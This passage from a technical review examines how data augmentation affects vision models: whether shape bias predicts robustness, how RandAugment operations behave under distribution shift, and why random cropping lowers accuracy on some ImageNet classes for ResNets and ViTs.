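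They measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images, and reliance on low or high frequencies as the share of accuracy that remains after filtering. They also measured the "critical band", the range of spatial frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. They compared these biases with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted, artistically rendered and adversarially perturbed images.

None of the biases predicted accuracy across all four kinds of picture. Shape bias correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on ordinary pictures, so networks that behaved more like people in the cue-conflict test tended to classify photographs less well. A strong texture bias did not guarantee high accuracy either. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that networks tend to misclassify, the network with the lowest shape bias (0.13) did 10.4% worse than the best network (0.17). Surprisingly,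 networks that relied more on high frequencies tended to generalise better, although people can barely use high-frequency pictures.

Many of the correlations in earlier studies disappeared once Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture constant. Others held for only one group of networks. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, so a study of only those networks can reach the opposite conclusion.

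Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, reached a similar result with different measures, which they used to try to explain why some networks do better under distribution shift than their ordinary accuracy predicts. For one measure, close to a test of invariance, they gradually replaced the amplitudes of an image's frequencies with those of another image, which leaves its outlines recognisable, and recorded how far they could go before the network changed its answer. This and related measures helped to explain the robustness of networks built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, but across all the networks and shifts no measure was consistently the best explanation, or even a strong one.

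### Raising shape bias on purpose

A correlation across trained models can be good enough for prediction, and a clear exception can refute a general rule. But a correlation can't show that raising one quantity would raise the other, because whatever raised the first may have changed other things too. A more useful experiment raises the first quantity in two different ways and checks whether the second rises both times.

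In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether shape bias makes networks more robust. Earlier work had found that training on pictures repainted in the style of paintings raised both shape bias and accuracy on noisy or blurred pictures, and many researchers credited the gain in accuracy to the increase in shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first on altered pictures and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. The altered pictures were stylised in one version and edge maps in another. Edge maps are black-and-white drawings of the outlines, with almost no texture.

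A network trained on stylised pictures and one trained on edge maps reached the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. Out of 400 cue-conflict pictures, the first chose the shape in 144 and the second in 155, compared with 63 for a network with ordinary training. Only stylised training considerably improved accuracy on corrupted pictures. If shape bias caused robustness, the edge-map network should have been at least as robust as the stylised one.

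Stylised edge maps gave the highest shape bias, but the best robustness came from blending those edges with the original photographs, which brought the texture back and strongly reduced shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product. The experiment used only 20 classes and one convolutional architecture, but one exception is enough to show that a higher shape bias doesn't reliably bring robustness.

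The same reasoning applies to 3-Augment. If a ViT trained with greyscale and blur does better on a shifted test set and also has a higher shape bias, training on unusual pictures could have produced both, and the shape bias may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### RandAugment's operations on six datasets

For each operation in RandAugment's list, Wiles and colleagues trained networks on images that received either that operation or no change, chosen at random. The test images had a property that was absent from training, such as a new object colour, hospital or camera location. They used ResNet-18 for the four simpler datasets and ResNet-50 for the two realistic ones.

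No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. The colour operation helped on most datasets but lowered accuracy on the tissue pictures. Inverting the picture helped on dSprites and Shapes3D (simple computer-drawn shapes) but hurt on MPI3D (pictures of objects on a robot arm), smallNORB (photographs of toys) and iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras).

The condition explains some of this. An inverted picture has new colours, so inversion may prepare a network for shapes in colours it hasn't trained on. Wildlife cameras don't produce negatives, so tolerating them doesn't help there, and which parts of an animal's coat are light and which are dark may help to identify it. MPI3D doesn't fit, because its test objects also have new colours and inversion still hurt. Wiles and colleagues propose that an augmentation helps when it resembles the real variation and otherwise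 wastes some of the network's capacity. This is plausible, but they didn't measure capacity, and in practice you often can't tell whether the resemblance was close enough until you see the result.

The choice of label matters as much as the choice of dataset, because an augmentation that looks essential for predicting one label can be useless for predicting another from the same images. On dSprites, networks had difficulty naming the shapes when the test colours were new. When Wiles and colleagues instead tested colour naming on new shapes, every method was nearly perfect.

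### Classes that lose accuracy

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that stronger random cropping raises average accuracy on ImageNet but substantially lowers it for some classes. The harm can carry over to other tasks. When they pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and applied it to iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, adding random crops to the pretraining lowered accuracy on one category from 70% to 30%. They picked this category out of thousands as a warning, so it shows how severe the harm can be but doesn't show how common it is.

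The same paper reports that weight decay harms some classes more than others, although it only shrinks the network's weights and doesn't train the network to be invariant to anything. Any kind of regularisation may therefore reduce accuracy unevenly across classes, and a class that loses accuracy under augmentation hasn't necessarily lost it because of an unwanted invariance.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, investigated why augmentation lowers accuracy on some classes. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 88 epochs with crops and flips, varying the minimum crop size from 8% to 99% of the picture and training ten networks at each setting. Lowering the minimum from 60% to the default 8% raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but reduced accuracy on the 50 classes that lost most from 59.1% to 53.9%.

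Much of this loss comes from ImageNet's labels, which give each picture one answer even when several are correct. With the ReaL labels, which accept every correct answer, the 50 classes lost about 1 point on average instead of 5. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. In an extreme case, accuracy on the barn spider fell from 63% to 47% with the original labels as the crops became stronger, but with the ReaL labels the strongest crops gave the best result. The network had started to predict another label that ReaL also accepts.

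The remaining losses are real mistakes, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but the network is still trained to label it "car". ImageNet also has a "wheel" class, so the network learns to label some wheels as cars. Invariance to cropping leads to this error because a network that gives a photograph and all its crops the same label must label the wheel "car".

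They sorted the confusions that grew with stronger crops into four kinds, leaving out animals because those labels are the least reliable.

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | "sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

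Overlap between two classes doesn't determine which one loses accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that with the strongest crops, the share of academic gown pictures that the network called mortarboards was 18.4 percentage points above its lowest value, while the reverse mistake became less common. Crops of the gown from pictures labelled "mortarboard" would have that effect. They instead suggest that crops showing only the mortarboard, labelled "academic gown", teach the network to answer "gown" for a mortarboard, which would have the opposite effect. Class size may also matter, since 21% of the 104 classes with fewer training pictures than the rest were among the most affected.

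Each class has only 50 validation pictures, and Kirichenko and colleagues used those same pictures both to choose the 50 worst classes and to measure the loss, so the loss on new photographs of these classes is probably somewhat smaller.

### Milder crops for a few classes

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that suffered from it, but this didn't solve the problem. They suspected that cropping most of the training set gives the network a general bias that also affects the uncropped classes.

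Kirichenko and colleagues argue that earlier work changed the cropping for the wrong classes. If the network mistakes wheels for cars, they argue, the cropping should change for cars. They therefore looked for the classes whose false positives (images of other classes mistaken for that class) increased most under strong cropping. For each of these classes, they chose the crop limit that minimized the total number of false positives and missed images of the class.

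| Crops in training | All classes | 50 most harmed | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8% of the picture, all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| At least 60%, all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder crops for 10 classes that attract mistakes | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Milder crops for 50 such classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

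Removing the crops from the harmed classes made their accuracy much worse. These classes lost the benefit of augmentation, and their competitors' crops still overlapped with them. Changing the crops for 50 of the classes that attract mistakes recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy and lowered average accuracy by about 0.1 points.

This supports the overlap explanation, but the recovery is probably slightly overstated, because the method picks the classes and their crop limits from mistakes on the validation images and then measures accuracy on the same images. The method also failed to repair a network that had already been trained. Five more epochs of training with the new crop limits lowered accuracy on the harmed classes from 53.9% to 53.4%.

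### Other datasets and a transformer

In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) repeated the cropping experiment on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They cut away a fixed share of each picture's width and height and enlarged the rest to the original size, increasing the share step by step.

The effect of cropping differed a great deal between classes. With ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crop removed 36% of each side. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crop removed 10%, and was near zero at 43%, where each crop covered about a third of the picture. A piece of a coat looks much like a piece of a shirt or a dress. Average accuracy also began to fall at much milder crops than on ImageNet, which isn't surprising for pictures 28 or 32 pixels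 wide.

EfficientNetV2-S, another convolutional network, behaved much like ResNet-50. A small Swin transformer was more robust or followed a different pattern. This is one of the few class-level results for a transformer trained from scratch, but it is weak evidence about DeiT. Angelakis and Rass deliberately left out the other regularisation, and without it their ResNet-50 reached at best 76.4% on CIFAR-10. Swin's attention is also local, unlike that of a plain ViT such as DeiT.

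### Colour jitter and pose

A learned invariance can also reduce accuracy on one kind of picture within a class. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, asked annotators to compare each ImageNet validation picture with three typical pictures of its class and mark which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour, texture, background and lighting, made it different. For each factor they computed an error ratio, the network's error rate on pictures with that factor divided by its error rate on all pictures.

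The preprint *ImageNet-X* (2022) trained ResNet-50 for 80 epochs with one augmentation at a time, at increasing strength. Its colour jitter included greyscale and solarisation, so it comes fairly close to 3-Augment. This jitter lowered the error ratio for images with unusual colours and brightness and raised it for unusual poses. Gaussian blur lowered the ratio for texture and, unexpectedly, for unusual subcategories such as rare breeds, but raised it for pose. Cropping lowered the ratio for pose and partial views and raised it for subcategories.

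Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe these as spill-over effects, and the preprint adds that benefits always seem to come with harm elsewhere. Part of that is arithmetic. Their analysis gives each picture one main factor. With $P(f)$ for the share of pictures that have factor $f$,

$$\sum_f P(f) \times \text{error ratio}(f) = 1,$$

so whenever one ratio falls, another has to rise. Suppose colour is the main factor in 20% of pictures and the error rate is 25% for every factor. If jitter lowers the error on the colour pictures to 19% and changes nothing else, the ratio for all the other factors rises from 1 to 1.05, although the network makes no new mistakes on them.

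A higher ratio for pose therefore doesn't prove that colour jitter lowers accuracy on unusual poses. The arithmetic would raise every ratio by the same proportion, so a clearly larger rise for pose would still be informative. Reporting the error rates alongside the ratios would show whether jitter did any harm.

### Tests on ViTs trained from scratch

Most of this evidence comes from ResNets. For the most direct test on a ViT trained from scratch, reported in their appendices, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ViT-S on ImageNet with different crop limits. As with ResNet-50, the strongest crops gave the best average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes, and the confusions were similar. Using milder crops for just ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. That is about three times ResNet-50's gain from ten classes, though the same caution about choosing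 settings on the validation images may apply.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied RandAugment's magnitude on ViT-S, from 1 to the usual 9. The strongest setting raised average accuracy by only about 0.5 points and lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. The pairs of classes that the model confused often differed in colour or texture, which RandAugment's colour operations disturb. Of the results on ViTs, this one best matches the flower example. But Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy and not invariance, so it is unclear whether the network stopped using colour.

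Chou scored the 2026 ViT-S models with both the original and the ReaL labels. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost when crops could be as small as 2.5% of the image, compared with the best of six minimum crop sizes for the same training length.

| Epochs | Loss, original labels | Loss, ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.59 points | 2.44 points |
| 60 | 1.20 points | 0.93 points |
| 90 | 0.54 points | 0.26 points |
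| 150 | 0.17 points | 0.08 points |
| 300 | none | none |

Very small crops look slightly less harmful when every correct label counts, as expected from the ResNet-50 results. But the differences are close to the noise, and the harm would shrink somewhat anyway because the networks make fewer mistakes under the ReaL labels. Label ambiguity explains very little of the loss in the 30-epoch runs.

An invariance can also help only on other datasets. Nauen and colleagues trained DeiT-S and DeiT-B with RandAugment on images in which they had moved the objects onto new backgrounds. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't improve, but accuracy after fine-tuning on other datasets did. ImageNet's validation images have the same typical backgrounds as its training images, so a network gains little there by ignoring backgrounds. Other datasets have different backgrounds. The recombined images also make the training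 data more varied in general, which could explain some of the gain.

The position experiments of Bruintjes and van Gemert come closest to testing the whole condition on ViTs, because they measured how much the networks relied on position as well as how accurate they were. Augmentations that move the object helped when position carried little information and hurt when the correct label depended partly on position. However, the networks were far smaller than DeiT.
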